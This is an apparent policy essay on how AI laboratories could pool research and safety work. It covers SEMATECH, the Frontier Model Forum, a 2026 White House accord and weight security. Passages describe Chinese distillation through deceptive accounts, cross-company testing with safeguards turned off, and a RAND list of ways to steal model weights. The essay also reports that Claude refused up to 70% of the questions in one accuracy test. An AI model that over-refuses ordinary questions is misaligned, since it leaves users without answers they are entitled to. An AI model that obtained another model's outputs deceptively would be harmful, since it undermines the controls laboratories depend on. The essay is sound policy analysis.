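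Rival drugmakers shared some production information in 2020. That July the Justice Department told six companies working on antibody treatments, including Eli Lilly, Amgen and AstraZeneca, that it would not challenge their plan to exchange information about factories and raw materials. They were not to discuss prices. Amgen later agreed to help make Lilly's antibody. This required Lilly to share manufacturing knowledge, but for making Lilly's own drug rather than a competing one.

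### What the chip makers shared in SEMATECH

The closest American precedent for a research pool is SEMATECH, which 14 chip makers, including Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments and AMD, founded in 1987 because they were losing ground to Japan. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year, and the members together contributed about the same. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. They built a factory in Austin, Texas, to test production methods and sent their own engineers to work there.

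SEMATECH's original plan was for members to develop manufacturing processes together. IBM and AT&T each contributed a process for making a memory chip, but members were unwilling to share the knowledge they competed on. Within a few years SEMATECH had turned to improving the equipment they all bought. Members agreed on what they needed, tested new machines and helped American suppliers fix faults. *SEMATECH and Collaborative Research*, a 1994 study by Peter Grindley, David Mowery and Brian Silverman, describes this change. Each company could benefit from a more reliable machine without revealing how it used the machine in its factories.

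Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared SEMATECH's members with other American chip makers in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996). They estimated that SEMATECH led its members to cut their combined research spending by about $300 million a year, which was more than the government contributed. This fits the idea that sharing avoids duplicated work, but lower spending doesn't prove that the members learned just as much.

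American chip makers regained their lead in world sales in the early 1990s, and supporters gave SEMATECH some of the credit. Its contribution is difficult to judge because Japan's economy slowed in the same years, South Korean companies took part of the memory market and Intel's processors sold extremely well. Three of the 14 founders had left by 1993. Smaller companies outside the consortium complained that the government was subsidising their largest competitors. Federal funding ended after 1996, and the members carried on without it.

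Like the chip makers in SEMATECH, AI laboratories have common engineering problems. They all struggle with chips that fail during long training runs, with cooling and with software that connects thousands of GPUs, and they could pool test results on these without disclosing how they train their models. This would save some compute, but far less than sharing the results of research experiments. SEMATECH's chip makers also depended on outside equipment suppliers who wanted their advice. Nvidia already gets feedback on its chips from every laboratory, so it does part of SEMATECH's job for its own commercial reasons.

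### What the laboratories share now

The laboratories already share some safety information. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members agreed in 2025 to exchange information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities in their models. SpaceX is not a member, according to Just Security.

The Forum is cautious even about a threat its members share, which suggests they are a long way from running joint experiments. Chinese companies have used deceptive accounts to collect large numbers of answers from American models and then trained their own models on them, a technique called distillation. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had been careful in discussing how to detect this and had not discussed how to counter it at all, because of antitrust law.

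In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models with some safeguards turned off. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests than it liked. OpenAI found that Claude refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more and made more mistakes. Each company sent its questions over the internet, as customers do, so neither needed the other's weights. At about the same time, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service but would still allow safety testing.

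In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, independent experts who get access similar to an employee's. OpenAI has evaluators whom the blogger Zvi, in *AI #195*, calls "somewhat embedded". Embedded evaluators like these may learn a lot about how a laboratory works, but no company would let them in if it expected them to pass its methods to competitors.

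OpenAI has also published figures on its progress in perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In *People must remain in control of the future*, it explained that it did so despite their "competitive sensitivity" because it wants the laboratories to agree on a common measure. Competitors can see from the figures how quickly OpenAI is improving, but not what methods it uses. OpenAI also complained that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

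Safety methods are easier to share than methods for building stronger models, and Amodei wants other companies to adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. But some methods serve both purposes. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on people's judgments of its behaviour, partly as safety research. Developers later used it to turn language models into helpful chatbots, including ChatGPT. Given this precedent, a laboratory may hesitate to publish a safety method that also improves its product.

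### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX's xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that the accord's commitments are voluntary. Each company will monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of fixing problems. At a meeting with officials on December 3, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

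The companies will also meet regularly to work out safety standards, but the accord does not create a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The reported terms do not cover shared research on more capable models or call for any company to lend chips. The president's signature also does not protect the companies from antitrust claims. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had argued, among other things, that officials knew of and approved their joint buying program. Section 708 would give the standards meetings better legal protection.

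In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders include Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, which suggests a report around the beginning of February 2027. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, it will also recommend ways to improve the federal response to AI incidents under existing powers. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* adds that it will not work as a research laboratory.

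The Force therefore won't pool anything itself, but it could recommend that others do. Section 708 is an existing power, and any agreement under it would need the advice of Ferguson's agency. Michael knows what the military would want from one. The published accounts of the charter don't mention compute, though, and the administration has so far preferred voluntary promises. Officials who tried to go further would face opposition from people close to Trump. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, calling Amodei's proposed safety law "regulatory capture".

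### Guarding a model that several companies hold

If several laboratories shared a model, each would need to protect it as well as the others do, because a thief would need only one copy. Suppose each company has a 5% chance of losing its weights to spies in a given year. If five of them hold copies of one model, and the risks are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one copy gets out. If one of the five is careless and has a 20% chance, the overall chance rises to 35%. These percentages are invented, but real risks would combine in much the same way.

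In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed a five-level security scale that companies could use. The levels range from stopping amateurs to stopping the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. The researchers listed 38 ways to attack a laboratory's weights, including bribing staff and breaking into buildings. They expected that any company would need years, and help from national security agencies, to reach the top level.

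A government could make one of these levels a condition of joining a pool and send inspectors to check compliance. It already does something similar for cloud companies that handle classified data. The accord's January deadline is for minimum internal standards on controls, and there is no sign yet that every signatory will have to protect its weights equally well. The Justice Department set up a task force in November to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), but prosecutors mostly act after a theft.

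Companies can limit the number of copies of a model's weights. Anthropic has to put Claude's weights on SpaceX's machines to run the model there, but newer Nvidia chips can keep a model encrypted while it runs, which makes it much harder for the building's owner to read. In a joint project, one site could hold the weights while engineers from other companies worked on them through monitored terminals. The engineers would still learn the methods, so this arrangement would protect the model better than it would protect each laboratory's secrets.

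Good security at one company also helps less if another company is less careful. Chinese developers can distil any comparable American model, so if Anthropic limits access to its best model for three months while a competitor sells a similar one to everybody, they can distil the competitor's. The laboratories would have to limit access together, which is the kind of agreement their lawyers fear most.
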